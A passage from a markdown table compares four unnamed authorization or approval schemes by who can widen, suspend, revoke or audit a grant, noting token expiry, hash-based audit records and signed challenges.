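| Widen | Nobody; a wider grant needs a new approval | No procedure given | Nobody without a new disclosure and approval | Nobody; another operation needs its own challenge |
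| Suspend | Nobody, unless the company adds the companion draft | An administrator | Authorised users and administrators | No procedure given; the token soon expires |
| Revoke | The user, the approver, an administrator or a policy | An administrator or a policy | Authorised users and administrators | No procedure given; the token soon expires |
| Audit | Anyone with access to the full record can recompute its hashes | Users for their own missions; administrators for their organisation's | Authorised auditors and policy staff, through the server's status reports and events | The service can compare the signed challenge with the token it received |
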